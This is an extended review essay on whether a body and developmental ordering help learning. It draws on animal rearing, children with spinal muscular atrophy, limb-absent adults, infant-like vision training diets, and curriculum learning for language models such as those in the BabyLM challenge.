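*Flexible Brains + Structured Bodies*, a 2026 review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, makes the broadest recent argument that learning depends on the body. It argues that brains can take on many functions, while the retina, inner ear, skin and muscles are relatively fixed and filter raw input into patterns. The body generates activity before birth that gives the cortex its first organisation, and after birth it generates the views from which an animal learns what objects are. The review concludes that object perception, which many people consider innate, develops automatically when a flexible network adapts to first-person visual input.

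Part of the evidence comes from controlled rearing, in which researchers decide what a newborn animal can see. They can raise a chick in virtual reality and train a vision model on simulated views of the same surroundings. If only the chick learned to recognise an object, its brain would probably have some advantage that the model lacked. If both learned, the views would be enough for a network that started with no knowledge of objects. Gwern cites a 2023 study by Pandey and colleagues that compared chicks with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Gwern argues that in this and several other narrow comparisons, networks learn from small amounts of data about as well as people or animals do.

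This work supports the claim that a body helps learning, because a body determines which views a learner gets. It also suggests that a machine may need only the views, since a model trained on recorded images has no muscles and never grows. Chicks also provide little evidence about a growth schedule, because they walk soon after hatching and skip the long immobile stage of human babies. The review emphasises the body's stability, which is a reason to copy its structure but not its growth.

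### Children who never crawled

Some children with spinal muscular atrophy develop without ever crawling or walking, because this inherited disease destroys the nerve cells in the spinal cord that drive the muscles. These children provide clearer evidence of how a lack of movement affects development than children whose conditions begin with a brain injury.

Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière describe three experiments with children aged about two to three who had type 2 spinal muscular atrophy, the intermediate form, and had never crawled, walked or driven a motorised wheelchair. In one experiment, 12 children watched an experimenter hide an object under a cup on a tray and turn the tray around, and they found the object as often as healthy children did. In another, 14 children were better than healthy children at working out where an object had gone after it moved, out of sight, among three places.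 In the third, 12 French-speaking children understood words for spatial relations as well as other children did and used them better, including the difficult phrases "in front of" and "behind".

The tray result is weaker evidence than it looks, because crawling gave healthy infants no advantage when the table turned. The children were also old enough to have caught up after a delay, and most could sit by the usual age. They may have learned by watching more closely, or by asking adults to move things for them. But if they reached a normal result another way, crawling and walking are not necessary for it.

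Type 1 is more severe. In *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children*, Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues (2021) studied 22 children aged 3 to 11, ten of whom had never been able to hold up their heads. An examiner pointed to each possible answer in turn, and the children signalled yes or no, some with only their eyes or eyebrows. On a test of visual reasoning, the median IQ was 120 and nobody scored below 100. The 13 children who took a grammar test had a median score equal to the average for their age.

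This sample probably overstates how well children with type 1 do in general, because it included only children in stable health who could signal yes and no, and their IQ was measured with a single kind of puzzle. An older study of 96 children and adolescents with the disease also found normal intelligence, but *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy* notes that 128 of the 261 patients in the original sample had died. Selection matters less here than it would for a medical forecast, because if good reasoning required a child to crawl or handle objects freely, even a selected group should not contain children who reason well without doing so.

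*Beyond Gross Motor Function* (Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues, October 2026) reports less encouraging results from 32 toddlers with type 1 who had received modern drug treatment. Their median cognitive score was 85, where the average is 100, and 14 scored below 85. Children who used their hands better had higher scores, while overall movement made no clear difference. Handling objects may help toddlers to think, but the link could also arise because some test items required reaching or handling, or because severe disease affected both the hands and the brain. Zappa and colleagues used a test that required no hand use, so their results are better evidence about reasoning in older children, though they cannot rule out a delay at age two.

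Severe cerebral palsy is harder to interpret because it results from damage to the developing brain. Karlsson, Honan and colleagues (2022) report in *A validation and acceptability study of cognitive testing* that about half of people with the condition have an intellectual disability, and that fewer than a third of children with it take standardised tests. *Communicative Development Inventories (CDIs) in etiologically diverse developmental conditions* reports that most children with cerebral palsy who cannot speak also learn to understand new words more slowly than usual. The brain damage alone, without the lack of movement, could explain these problems. According to *Eye-tracking as a measure of receptive vocabulary in non-verbal children*, other children may understand language well but be unable to speak, so the people around them underestimate them.

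### Missing limbs and missing senses

Some theories hold that people understand an action by silently rehearsing it in their own motor system. If so, a person born without arms should have trouble understanding what other people do with theirs. Vannuscorps and Caramazza tested this in eight experiments with people whose arms were missing or severely shortened from birth (*Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, 2016). Despite some variation, these people could recognise, predict and remember arm actions as efficiently as others.

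Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023) qualified this in a larger follow-up, *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, which compared eight such people with 27 others. Both groups needed about the same amount of video to recognise mimed actions, such as playing a guitar. The researchers then showed the actor only as moving dots at the main joints. Seven people who lacked typical arms but had legs recognised a median of 10 out of 20 arm actions, against 14 for the comparison group. They did slightly better than that group on leg actions. Experience of moving one's own arms therefore seems to help when the picture is poor, but people can understand ordinary actions without it. These participants had still spent decades watching other people's arms and using the rest of their own bodies.

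Gwern states, without citing a study, that blind and deaf people do much worse on language tasks but often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. If so, the quantity of sensory input cannot be what makes people learn efficiently. The claim about language is too broad, given how well the deaf people in Mayberry and Lock's study who had signed from birth learned English. The claim about reasoning is plausible and would mean that neither sight nor hearing is necessary for normal fluid intelligence. But a blind child can hear and touch, a deaf child can see, and both usually move around and have people to teach them. Studies of disability can therefore show that a person can do without one part of the body's contribution at a time, but not what would happen to a learner with no body.

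### Robots and general models

Machines can provide that test. If bodily experience taught something that general intelligence needs, training on robot data should make a model better at tasks unrelated to robots. Gwern reports that it brought no such gain in Gato, a 2022 DeepMind network that learned to control robots, play games and handle text. But robots improved when engineers gave them models that had learned from text and images. Google DeepMind took this approach in 2025, when it built its robot-control model Gemini Robotics on the general model Gemini 2.0.

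Gato is weak evidence against the value of a body, because it was a small model by later standards and robot data are scarce. A fairer test would train two large models on the same data, except that one would also get a great deal of robot data and the other an equal amount of extra text. Researchers would compare the models on reasoning and language. They could also check which model needed less data to reach a given score, because a body might make learning more efficient even if it were unnecessary for broad ability.

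The success of general models in robotics shows that a learner can get a lot of useful knowledge about the physical world without a body of its own. That knowledge still came from bodies, since people who could see, touch and move wrote the text and took the pictures the models learned from. Engineers who already have this material do not need to know whether broad intelligence could develop without it.

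## Training vision models on what infants see, in order

A newborn sees a blurred, faint and almost colourless world. Psychologists have measured how quickly each of these limits eases with age, so engineers can filter a network's training images to match a baby's sight at each age and show them in that order. They can also train a second network on the same filtered images in random order, which nobody could do with a child. This makes vision the best place so far to test whether developmental order helps a machine.

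### Waves before sight

In mice, retinal waves help to organise the visual system before the eyes open. They come in three stages, according to *A toolbox for navigating and analyzing the spatiotemporal properties of retinal waves*. From day 16 of gestation until birth, the activity is diffuse and irregular. For about the first ten days after birth, slow waves driven by the chemical acetylcholine cross large areas of the retina roughly once a minute. From around day 10, faster waves driven by another chemical, glutamate, first activate the cells that will later signal light turning on, then those that will signal light turning off.

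In 2021 Ge and colleagues reported that shortly before a mouse's eyes open, retinal waves tend to travel in one direction. AAAS's *Spontaneous retinal waves simulate optical flow before neonatal mice can see* compares this to practice for moving through the world, because a scene moves across the retina in the same direction when an animal moves forward. *Pre-training artificial neural networks with spontaneous retinal activity improves motion prediction* (May, Dauphin and Gjorgjieva, 2024) says that when Ge and colleagues suppressed this bias, neurons in the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the midbrain, became less selective for the direction of movement.

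Mice that lack one acetylcholine receptor do not have the slow waves of the first week. *The influence of spontaneous and visual activity* found that their retinas can barely distinguish horizontal directions of movement, while normal mice develop this ability even without visual experience. The mutant mice still had the later one-way waves, so the sweep of those waves cannot be enough for a mouse to detect direction. The researchers do not know how the earlier waves contribute.

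### Pretraining networks on waves

In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) tested how much organisation such activity could produce in a network with few built-in assumptions about images. They trained small transformers on up to 160,000 frames of simulated waves. The learning rule pushed the network to represent frames from the same 300 milliseconds similarly and other frames differently. After training, early layers grouped lines by angle, later layers grouped objects by shape rather than colour, and units in later layers drew on larger parts of the image. Newborn visual systems have a similar organisation, which was absent from the untrained networks.

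When Pandey and colleagues scrambled the frames, the organisation failed to appear. This tests the role of smooth movement over fractions of a second, not developmental order. The failure is unsurprising, since a rule that learns from neighbouring frames can learn little when those frames are unrelated. Pandey and colleagues conclude that genes need not play a central role in organising the visual system. But in an animal, genes help build the retina that produces the waves, so they could still shape the result by determining what the brain trains on.

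The experiment also did not test whether the networks became better at any task. May and colleagues tested this by training networks to predict the next frame of a video. Some videos imitated a mouse's view as it ran along a corridor, and others came from a camera on a cat's head. Networks pretrained on waves started out better and learned faster, but after full training on the corridor videos, all the networks performed about equally well.

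Those networks had received extra training, so May and colleagues also replaced some of the natural video with waves and kept the total training time the same. The wave-trained network still performed better, but only temporarily. This is close to the comparison that Kirchner proposed in his debate with Byrnes, and the result partly supports each side, since waves can be better early training material than real scenes without improving the final result. Moving squares worked about as well as waves, which suggests that the useful ingredient was an edge travelling across the image.

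Other studies found that pretraining on retinal waves improved object recognition. Ligeralde, Kuang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unsupervised learning on spontaneous retinal activity leads to efficient neural representation geometry* that pretraining a network on simulated waves and on recordings from real retinas made it better at recognising objects that had shifted position. In *ReWaRD*, pretraining on waves helped about as much as a leading alternative pretraining method.

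### Why poor sight might help

The psychologists Gerald Turkewitz and Patricia Kenny suggested in 1982 that a young animal's weak senses may be useful because they limit how much the brain has to organise at once. Lukas Vogelsang and colleagues applied this idea to blurred vision in 2018. A baby who cannot see fine detail has to combine information from large areas of a face. A child who first sees after late cataract surgery starts with sharper sight and may never have to do this, which could explain some of these children's lasting trouble with faces. When the researchers trained face-recognition networks on blurred pictures before sharp ones, the first layers picked up coarser patterns, and the networks performed best across varying amounts of blur.

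In 2024, Marin Vogelsang and colleagues made a similar case for colour. Newborns have immature colour-sensing cells, but children who gain sight years later do not. These children were much worse at recognising pictures in grey than in colour. Networks trained on grey pictures before coloured ones recognised pictures better when the researchers removed or changed the colours.

Infants' vision is both blurry and weak in colour, so Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues combined the two in *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* (2025). They trained one network on blurred grey photographs for 100 epochs (passes through the data), then on sharp coloured ones for another 100. They trained a comparison network on sharp coloured photographs for all 200. Only the first network developed a large group of first-layer filters that responded to coarse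 patterns and were largely insensitive to colour. It also relied more on an object's overall shape. Deleting its least colour-sensitive filters, less than a quarter of the total, eliminated this reliance on shape. Deleting as many of the most colour-sensitive filters had no comparable effect.

This suggests that early training could have a lasting effect because the network learns coarse filters while it has nothing else to use, and later layers continue to depend on them. But the comparison network never saw a blurred grey photograph, so it was not a control trained on the same images in shuffled order.

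### A visual diet from birth to age 25

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) present the most detailed version of the idea in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. They collected decades of measurements of human sight from birth to age 25, fitted smooth curves to them, and used the curves to filter every training picture according to the network's simulated age.

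The acuity filter blurs the picture. Eye doctors write normal sight as 20/20, while a person with 20/600 sight has to be 20 feet from something that others can make out at 600. Lu and colleagues convert acuity into blur like this:

blur in pixels = 4 × (picture width ÷ 100) × (20/600 ÷ current acuity)

For a picture 100 pixels wide, the blur is 4 pixels at 20/600, 0.4 pixels at 20/60 and about 0.13 pixels at 20/20.

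The contrast filter is less familiar. Any picture can be rewritten as a sum of wave patterns, from broad bands of light and dark to fine ripples, each with its own strength. The filter deletes every pattern weaker than a cut-off and rebuilds the picture from the rest:

cut-off = strength of the strongest pattern × starting threshold × (1 − contrast sensitivity)

Sensitivity rises from 0 to 1 as the simulated child grows, so the cut-off falls to zero. In one version, the cut-off starts at one ten-thousandth of the strongest pattern's strength, and the filter deletes any pattern weaker than that. When sensitivity reaches half its adult level, the cut-off is one twenty-thousandth. Beyond a chosen age, the cut-off falls faster because the formula also divides it by a number that grows with age.

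The colour filter mixes each picture with a grey copy of itself:

filtered picture = (1 − colour sensitivity) × grey copy + colour sensitivity × original

To measure the effect, Lu and colleagues used pictures with conflicting cues, such as an aeroplane with the texture of elephant skin. Shape bias is the number of answers that name the shape, divided by the number that name either the shape or the texture. Adults score about 0.96 and four-year-olds about 0.90, while standard networks typically score between 0.2 and 0.4. The score ignores answers that match neither cue, so a network that named the shape in 30 pictures out of 100, the texture in 10 and something irrelevant in 60 would still score 0.75.

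The researchers tried 48 combinations of settings on a small set of pictures and chose three to use on 1.5 million photographs of 565 kinds of object. A network trained in the ordinary way had a shape bias of 0.34 and identified 63.0% of ordinary photographs correctly. The version chosen for accuracy, which imitated infant vision moderately, raised the shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0%. A balanced version, which imitated it more strongly, reached a shape bias of 0.83, but its accuracy fell to about 58.7%. The version chosen for shape bias reached 0.90, level with four-year-olds.

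The version with the highest shape bias developed most slowly, at one month of simulated age per epoch, compared with two for the balanced version and four for the accurate one. This comparison can't isolate the effect of slow development, because a network that develops more slowly also sees more heavily filtered pictures, and the three versions had different contrast settings.

Eight other architectures, including transformers, also gained shape bias from the balanced diet. On a test with shapes hidden in scenes, such as a guitar formed by the outlines of a city, a network trained on the strongest diet named the shape 36% of the time, compared with 9% for a network trained the ordinary way. The balanced diet also made networks harder to fool. Under one standard attack, which alters pixels slightly to cause mistakes, accuracy rose from 11% to 39%.

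Contrast had the largest effect of the three filters. In one comparison, the full diet gave a shape bias of 0.85, contrast development alone gave 0.73, acuity with colour gave 0.44, and acuity alone gave 0.41. Lu and colleagues explain that strong, broad patterns carry an object's overall shape, while weak ones mostly carry texture. The contrast filter removes the weak broad patterns that blurring keeps.

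The advantage of contrast over acuity was a surprise, because earlier work had concentrated on blur. But each combination had only one training run, and the contrast filter only roughly imitates what infants see. Fine detail in photographs usually has low contrast, so the filter also removes much of what blurring would. Part of the advantage may therefore come from how the filters were designed.

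### Order or mixture

Lu and colleagues also ran a shuffled-order control, in which the simulated age varied at random. Shape bias was markedly lower than with the normal order from a simulated age of 20 months onward, and this held across three runs of each version. Recent training on sharp pictures is unlikely to explain the difference. The ordered network trained on nearly normal pictures in the later part of its training, which should have made it rely more on texture, but it still relied more on shape than the shuffled network did.

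However, the researchers made this comparison only for shape bias, so the better resistance to noise, bad weather and attacks might have come from seeing filtered pictures in any order. Ordinary training already included some random blurring and greying, so a little of that was not enough to produce the better resistance. But ordinary training did not include the contrast filter, which had the largest effect.

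Earlier work on blur suggests that mixing blurred and sharp pictures matters more than their order. Vogelsang and colleagues describe a result, apparently from Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in which networks gained a modest shape bias whether blurred pictures came before sharp ones or the two were mixed throughout. In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, Raj and Gandhi (2025) found that networks trained first on blurred pictures became much worse at recognising them after moving on to sharp ones, so they kept some blurred pictures in later training. In their schedule for one set of small pictures, about 20% of the pictures in the last and longest stage were still blurred.

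With that addition, Raj and Gandhi cut errors on damaged images by up to 8.3% compared with ordinary training, with little loss of accuracy on clean ones. They argue that the initial lack of detail is essential, disputing an earlier claim that early blur does a network lasting harm. But they had to bring the blur back, which shows that early experience alone did not give the networks a lasting ability to handle blurred images.

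Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, designed a set of experiments that can put numbers on order and mixture. Their diet, CATDiet, moves from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp, and teaches the network to represent neighbouring video frames in similar ways. The network learns without labels from videos of objects. For the colour part of the diet, the researchers compared several orders and measured errors on damaged images, on a scale where 100 equals the errors of AlexNet, an older network:

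| Training pictures | Error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Grey to colour | 84.8 |
| The same pictures in random order | 87.3 |
| Full colour throughout | 90.8 |
| Colour to grey | 94.1 |

Including faded pictures in random order improved the score by 3.5 points, and putting them in developmental order improved it by another 2.5, so more than half of the gain came from including the pictures at all. The bad result for the reversed order is harder to interpret, because that network had just finished training on nearly grey pictures when it was given coloured ones.

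Order also affected depth perception. After training on the full diet, each network judged which of two objects in a computer-drawn scene was closer. The ordered network did better than the shuffled one, which levelled off at 61.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Cai and colleagues also drew three views of a visual cliff as a crawling baby would see it. The ordered network judged all three correctly and the shuffled one did not, but guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

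Their strongest test used video from a camera on one child's head. They used the infant diet for the first 30% of training and ordinary pictures for the rest. In the shuffled control, only the first part was out of order, so both networks finished on the same kind of material. Cai and colleagues repeated this with two types of network and two methods of learning without labels, SimCLR and DINO:

| Network | Objects: ordered | Objects: shuffled | Objects: ordinary | Depth: ordered | Depth: shuffled | Depth: ordinary |
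|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, SimCLR | 54.5% | 50.0% | 48.8% | 72.5% | 66.6% | 64.4% |
| Convolutional, SimCLR | 63.0% | 56.3% | 54.9% | 68.6% | 61.8% | 63.9% |
| Transformer, DINO | 55.1% | 52.4% | 54.6% | 78.9% | 75.8% | 74.5% |
| Convolutional, DINO | 59.9% | 43.5% | 52.6% | 66.9% | 60.8% | 64.1% |

Nearly all of the benefit here comes from the order. The ordered networks scored higher than the shuffled ones in every row, by 3 to 16 points on objects and 3 to 7 on depth, while the shuffled networks did about as well as ordinarily trained networks or worse. This is the best evidence in machines that the order of visual experience matters, because the advantage lasted through a long period of identical training.

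Some of the gap may still come from failed training runs on shuffled data. In another experiment, with videos of 50 kinds of object, the shuffled DINO transformer recognised only 17% of objects, compared with 80% for both the ordered and the ordinary versions. A drop that large looks like a failed run, which different settings might have fixed. The ordered version was also no more accurate than the ordinary one, though it made fewer errors on damaged images.

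Order therefore affects vision models, but the size of the effect depends on the test. It was smaller than the effect of the mixture in the colour experiment and larger on the head-camera video. Nobody has yet put as much effort into finding the best random mixture as into finding the best schedule. The schedules were based on human development but also came partly from trial and error, since Lu and colleagues chose among 48 versions and Cai and colleagues searched for the best length of the infant phase.

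### Age order in infants' own video

Filters can imitate a baby's eyesight, but head cameras also record what is in front of the baby. A young baby's view changes more slowly and is less varied than a toddler's. Sheybani and colleagues (2023) trained networks on head-camera video sorted by age and got the best results when they started with the youngest infants. They attributed the benefit to the slower, simpler scenes those infants saw.

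Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, found no such benefit from age order. They trained a model on 132 hours of video from one child, recorded between 9 and 30 months of age. One version went through the video once in order of age, with shuffling only within periods of five minutes to a day. It did about as well as the version without age order. The results need not conflict, because these recordings left out the first nine months, and the team used the ordered version mainly to check that the model could learn from a continuous stream of experience.

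A different learning objective had a much larger effect. Networks that learn from infants' video usually do far worse than the same networks trained on photographs that people have selected. Aw and colleagues' model, the zero-shot world model, learns by prediction:

1. The model receives one video frame in full and about 10% of a second frame, recorded 150 to 450 milliseconds later.
2. It has to fill in the rest of the second frame. The first frame shows what things look like, so the model must use the few visible patches to work out how the camera and the objects have moved.
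3. After training, the researchers change one small patch of the input and compare the model's new prediction with its old one. If they shift a patch on a cup and the rest of the cup moves with it in the prediction, those pixels belong to one object.

"Zero-shot" means the model performs a task without being given examples of that task with correct answers. For instance, the procedure judges depth by comparing the views from two side-by-side cameras and measuring how far each point appears to move.

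The main version trained on 868 hours of video from 34 children, about three months of a child's waking life. It correctly judged which of two points was farther away more than 90% of the time. On one test of real video, it tracked moving points about as well as leading systems trained with labels. It separated objects about as well as some systems trained for that task, but not as well as the best ones. The version trained on only one child's video performed similarly on most tasks.

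To test whether the learning objective mattered, Aw and colleagues trained other versions on the same video but hid equal shares of both frames. These versions did substantially worse, which supports Byrnes's expectation that the big gains would come from better learning algorithms, not from the order of the data. The method of reading out answers also mattered, and the researchers designed it by hand, so the model does not show that a network could discover all these skills by itself.

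The model's abilities also appeared at different times without a developmental schedule. Aw and colleagues measured how far into training each ability reached 80% of its eventual improvement. This took 5% of training for judging depth, 9% for predicting how objects move when a hand pushes or lifts them, 17% for tracking movement, and 70% for separating objects. The researchers warn that the exact order may reflect how hard each test was. Still, the result agrees with the studies of adopted children, in which the order of language stages came mostly from the learning problem.

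### What robust vision contributes to general intelligence

These experiments are most relevant to human-like perception and errors. Lu and colleagues' diet makes a network's mistakes more like a person's, but even here the improvement is uneven. In Cai and colleagues' head-camera experiment, one network recognised fewer black silhouettes after the ordered diet (41%) than after ordinary training (54%), even though silhouettes have no texture to rely on.

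The connection with broad ability is much weaker. On the hidden-shapes test, Lu and colleagues' small network beat the general models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 15% and 21%. Yet those models could hold a conversation and write programs, while the small network could only label pictures. Good vision for shape is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for broad ability.

Vision research might matter most for general intelligence through its work on data efficiency. A model that learns about depth, movement and solid objects from one child's video comes closer to human learning than one that needs millions of hours. But Aw and colleagues' model does not learn what things are called, and they did not test whether it understands that a hidden object still exists. Its efficiency came mainly from what it had to predict, and it stayed efficient whether or not the video was shown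 in order of the child's age.

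## Ordering text for language models

Showing pictures in developmental order helped some vision models, but text might not work the same way. A baby's blurry eyesight hides detail, but a baby hears adults' full sentences from the first day, alongside the simpler speech that parents use with babies. Engineers can still imitate the general progression by training a language model on simple text before complex text. Language models have the broadest abilities of any machines so far, so a benefit from ordering text would be stronger evidence about general intelligence than the benefit in vision is.

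### Starting small

In 1993 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in an artificial language that resembled English. Such a network reads one word at a time and carries forward a memory of earlier words. Some sentences had clauses inside them, as in "boys who chase the dog see girls", where the network must retain "boys" to predict "see" rather than "sees". The network failed to learn the grammar when Elman gave it all the sentences at once. It succeeded when he began with simple sentences and gradually added complex ones. It also succeeded on the full mixture when he erased its memory every few words at first and then less and less often. This second method is closer to brain development, because the learner changes while the data stay the same.

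Elissa Newport, the psychologist who studied deaf adults' grammar, had already proposed a similar idea, the "less is more" hypothesis that children learn grammar well partly because they remember so little of what they hear. A child who retains only small pieces of speech has few combinations to compare, and so finds word endings and other small parts more easily. An adult retains whole phrases and may never break them into parts.

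Douglas Rohde and David Plaut challenged Elman's result in 1999. Their networks learned similar languages from the full mixture. Starting small even hurt learning when they made the language more like English by adding rules of meaning, such as which nouns can go with which verbs. These rules provide extra clues about which words belong together in a long sentence, and a network that sees only simple sentences at first can't learn to use those clues until later. Rohde and Plaut suspected that Elman's network had failed on the full mixture because its starting weights were too close to zero. If so, starting small seemed helpful only because it was compared with a badly tuned alternative.

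### A puzzle in which order matters

Order can make an enormous difference in principle. Suppose a network sees random strings of 50 bits, each 0 or 1, and has to say whether ten particular bits contain an odd or even number of 1s. This property is called parity. Nobody tells the network which ten bits count, and there are many possibilities:

sets of 10 bits out of 50 = 50! ÷ (10! × 40!) ≈ 10.3 billion

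The puzzle is hard because finding only some of the bits doesn't improve a learner's accuracy. A learner that has found nine of the ten bits still gets half its answers wrong, because the missing bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and reverses the answer when it is 1. This leaves gradient descent with almost none of the small improvements it relies on.

A teacher can help by setting intermediate targets. At first the correct answer depends on only one of the ten bits, which the learner can find by checking at most 50 candidates. The next target is the parity of that bit and a second one, which leaves 49 candidates, and so on up to the tenth bit:

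50 + 49 + 48 + … + 41 = 455 checks at most

Much of this saving comes from the content of the extra lessons. If the teacher shuffled all ten kinds of lesson together but labelled each lesson with its kind, a suitable learner could still work through them one bit at a time.

A different learning algorithm would not need the lessons. Each string and its answer form an equation with 50 unknowns, one for each bit, where the unknown is 1 if the bit counts and 0 if it doesn't. Slightly more than 50 random strings usually provide enough equations, and a computer can solve them almost instantly by elimination, using arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. This method fails if some of the answers are wrong, but when the data is clean, the difficulty comes from gradient descent rather than the puzzle itself.

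The teacher could also keep the target the same and change the strings. Suppose only 5% of the bits are 1s. Most strings then have few or no 1s among the ten bits that count, so each of those bits has a detectable effect on the parity by itself. The parity is odd about 69% of the time when one of them is 1 and 31% when it is 0. For a bit that doesn't count, the figure is about 33% either way. A network can learn from this difference by gradient descent before training moves on to ordinary strings. In 2023, Elisabetta Cornacchia and Elchanan Mossel showed mathematically that curricula of this kind can greatly reduce the computation a network needs.

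Language is much easier for gradient descent to learn than parity, because even partial knowledge of language improves a model's predictions. A model that has learned only that a noun often follows "the" predicts text better than one that has learned nothing. Simple patterns like this occur throughout ordinary text, so a model can learn them without anyone ordering the text to present them first.

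### The BabyLM challenge

The best-known tests of child-like training come from BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023. Researchers train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words, and 100 million is about as many as a person hears before mastering a language. The standard 100-million-word collection includes about 29 million words of conversation with children and 26 million words of children's stories, along with film subtitles, adult conversation and an encyclopedia in simple English (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). Since 2025, the rules have also limited training to the equivalent of ten passes through the text.

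Many teams have sorted the text by hand-made measures of difficulty, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary or complexity of grammar. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, conclude that these orders have not consistently improved results. Curriculum learning was again the most popular approach in the 2025 competition, but the most successful teams changed the architecture or what the model had to predict. These were some of the average scores on language tasks:

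| Model | How it learns | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Predicts the next word | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT, best version | Predicts both next words and hidden words | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| AMLM-Hard-Decay | Fills in hidden words, chosen for being hard to predict | 58.3 | – |
| Simple Diffusion | Fills in hidden words by a diffusion method | – | 58.4 |

GPT-BERT had won the previous year's competition, and the organisers used it as a baseline. No new entry trained on 100 million words beat it. When trained on the same text, it scored about eight points higher than GPT-2, though the two models differ in several ways besides what they predict.

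GPT-BERT's training did start small in one way. The model was trained on passages of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the first 60% of its training, then 256, then 512. This resembles the gradually lengthening memory of Elman's network, but we can't tell from the scores how much of GPT-BERT's performance comes from this schedule rather than its other features.

*The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), a report on a competition for Chinese language models, provides a more direct comparison. One of the top entries was trained on sequences of up to 32 tokens, then up to 64, then up to 128, and finally on the full text. Its average score for language understanding was 60.99, compared with 59.70 for a similar model trained without a curriculum. The shortest sequences fit within every limit, so the model may also have seen them more often. Even if the whole gain came from order, it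 is much smaller than the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-BERT.

Child-like content has not been decisive either. Bazin and colleagues report that speech addressed to children made up only about 10% of the training text for the second competition's winning model, and none of it for the 2025 winner under the 10-million-word limit. Wilcox et al. (2025), who include the organisers of the first competition, conclude that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized amount of text, but not yet in the way a human mind plausibly could. The 2026 competition keeps both word limits and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

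### Orders that come from the model

Text that is easy for a child may not be easy for a network. In *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025) therefore used a network to choose the order of the training text. They first trained a model on shuffled text. At ten points during training, they calculated how each document would change the weights and compared this with the average change across all documents. A document scored highly if the two were similar, meaning that learning from it would also help with most of the other text. They then trained new models on documents sorted by this score.

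One study trained 84 models of about 100 million weights, using two architectures, three collections of 10 million words and 14 orderings of the text. Changing the order alone produced large gains. The best orders beat random order by more than 10 percentage points with the RoBERTa architecture, which fills in hidden words, and by more than 4 with Llama, which predicts the next word.

However, the gains do not support starting with easy material, because sorting from low scores to high worked about as well as the reverse. The RoBERTa models may also have had an unusually weak baseline. Of the 39 combinations of non-random order and text collection, 37 did better than random order. One of these, a hand-made order running from speech addressed to children to written English, gained almost 12 points on the standard BabyLM text. Since almost any order helped, including opposite ones, the random-order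 runs probably had a problem that better settings might have fixed. The smaller gains with Llama are more convincing.

This method also needs a complete earlier training run to produce the scores, and a child has no equivalent. It fits better with the idea that trial and error could succeed, since the researchers trained a model, measured which text was useful for training it and used the result to train a better one. The two 2025 winners in the table do something similar within a single run by concentrating on hidden words that the model has trouble predicting.

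### Larger models and the same text

Small models trained on little text might need help that larger ones don't. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 models of 0.5 billion to 3 billion weights on up to 100 billion tokens. They sorted text by measures such as readability, variety of vocabulary, and compressibility. With the better measures, models trained from easy to hard text matched the best score of a model trained on shuffled text in 18% to 45% fewer steps, although the 45% figure is for coming within half a percent of that score.

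When the models trained on all of the same 10 billion tokens, most of the advantage disappeared by the end. It lasted longer when the researchers used sorted text as a warm-up and then trained every model on another 10 billion tokens in random order. The best of these models finished 3.5% ahead of one trained on shuffled text throughout, but it had skipped the last part of the sorted text. A fairer comparison is the model trained on all of the sorted text, which finished 2.6% ahead. That model and the shuffled-text model ended on the same shuffled material, so recent training cannot explain the lead.

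Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining: An Analysis of Learning Dynamics*, trained models for longer and found less benefit from ordering the text. Their models had 14 million to 410 million weights and read 300 billion tokens, with the same passages in different orders. They sorted the text by the age at which people typically learn each word, by how common the words are, or by the variety of verbs. Random order made the smaller models less stable, and their predictions eventually got worse, but sorting the text largely prevented this. The difference had almost disappeared at 410 million weights, and a comparison of two orders at 1 billion weights also found only small effects.

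Sorting the training text had mixed effects on grammar. Sorting by variety of verbs improved accuracy on one kind of question by about nine percentage points on average, but not in the largest of these models. Sorting by how common the words are reduced accuracy on phrases such as "at least" by about 14 points. Sorting by the ages at which people learn words had no consistent effect. That order wasn't very child-like in practice, because text with low scores on these measures included a lot of computer code and structured data. Sorting also changed which websites and other sources appeared at each stage of training, so even a clear benefit could have come from the order of subjects instead of the order of difficulty.

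### Learning rates and the best data

These studies may have reached different results because Zhang and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, while Elgaar and Amiri used a standard schedule in which it falls during training. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) show in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* that the schedule matters when the most valuable text comes last. They trained models of 1.5 billion weights on 30 billion tokens of web text that another program had scored for quality. One version received the text in random order, and the other received it from lowest quality to highest.

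In Luo and colleagues' standard schedule, the learning rate falls from 0.003 to 0.00001, so a text at the end changes the weights only about one three-hundredth as much as it would at the peak. The model therefore reads its best text when it can learn least from it. Simply keeping the rate high leaves too much random variation in the final weights, so the researchers averaged the weights from several late points in training to reduce it. These were the average scores on eight tests:

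| Learning rate | Random order | Best text last |
|---|---|---|
| Falls gradually throughout | 49.13 | 49.73 |
| Stays high, then falls to almost zero | 50.56 | 50.34 |
| Stays constant, with averaging at the end | 49.94 | 50.95 |

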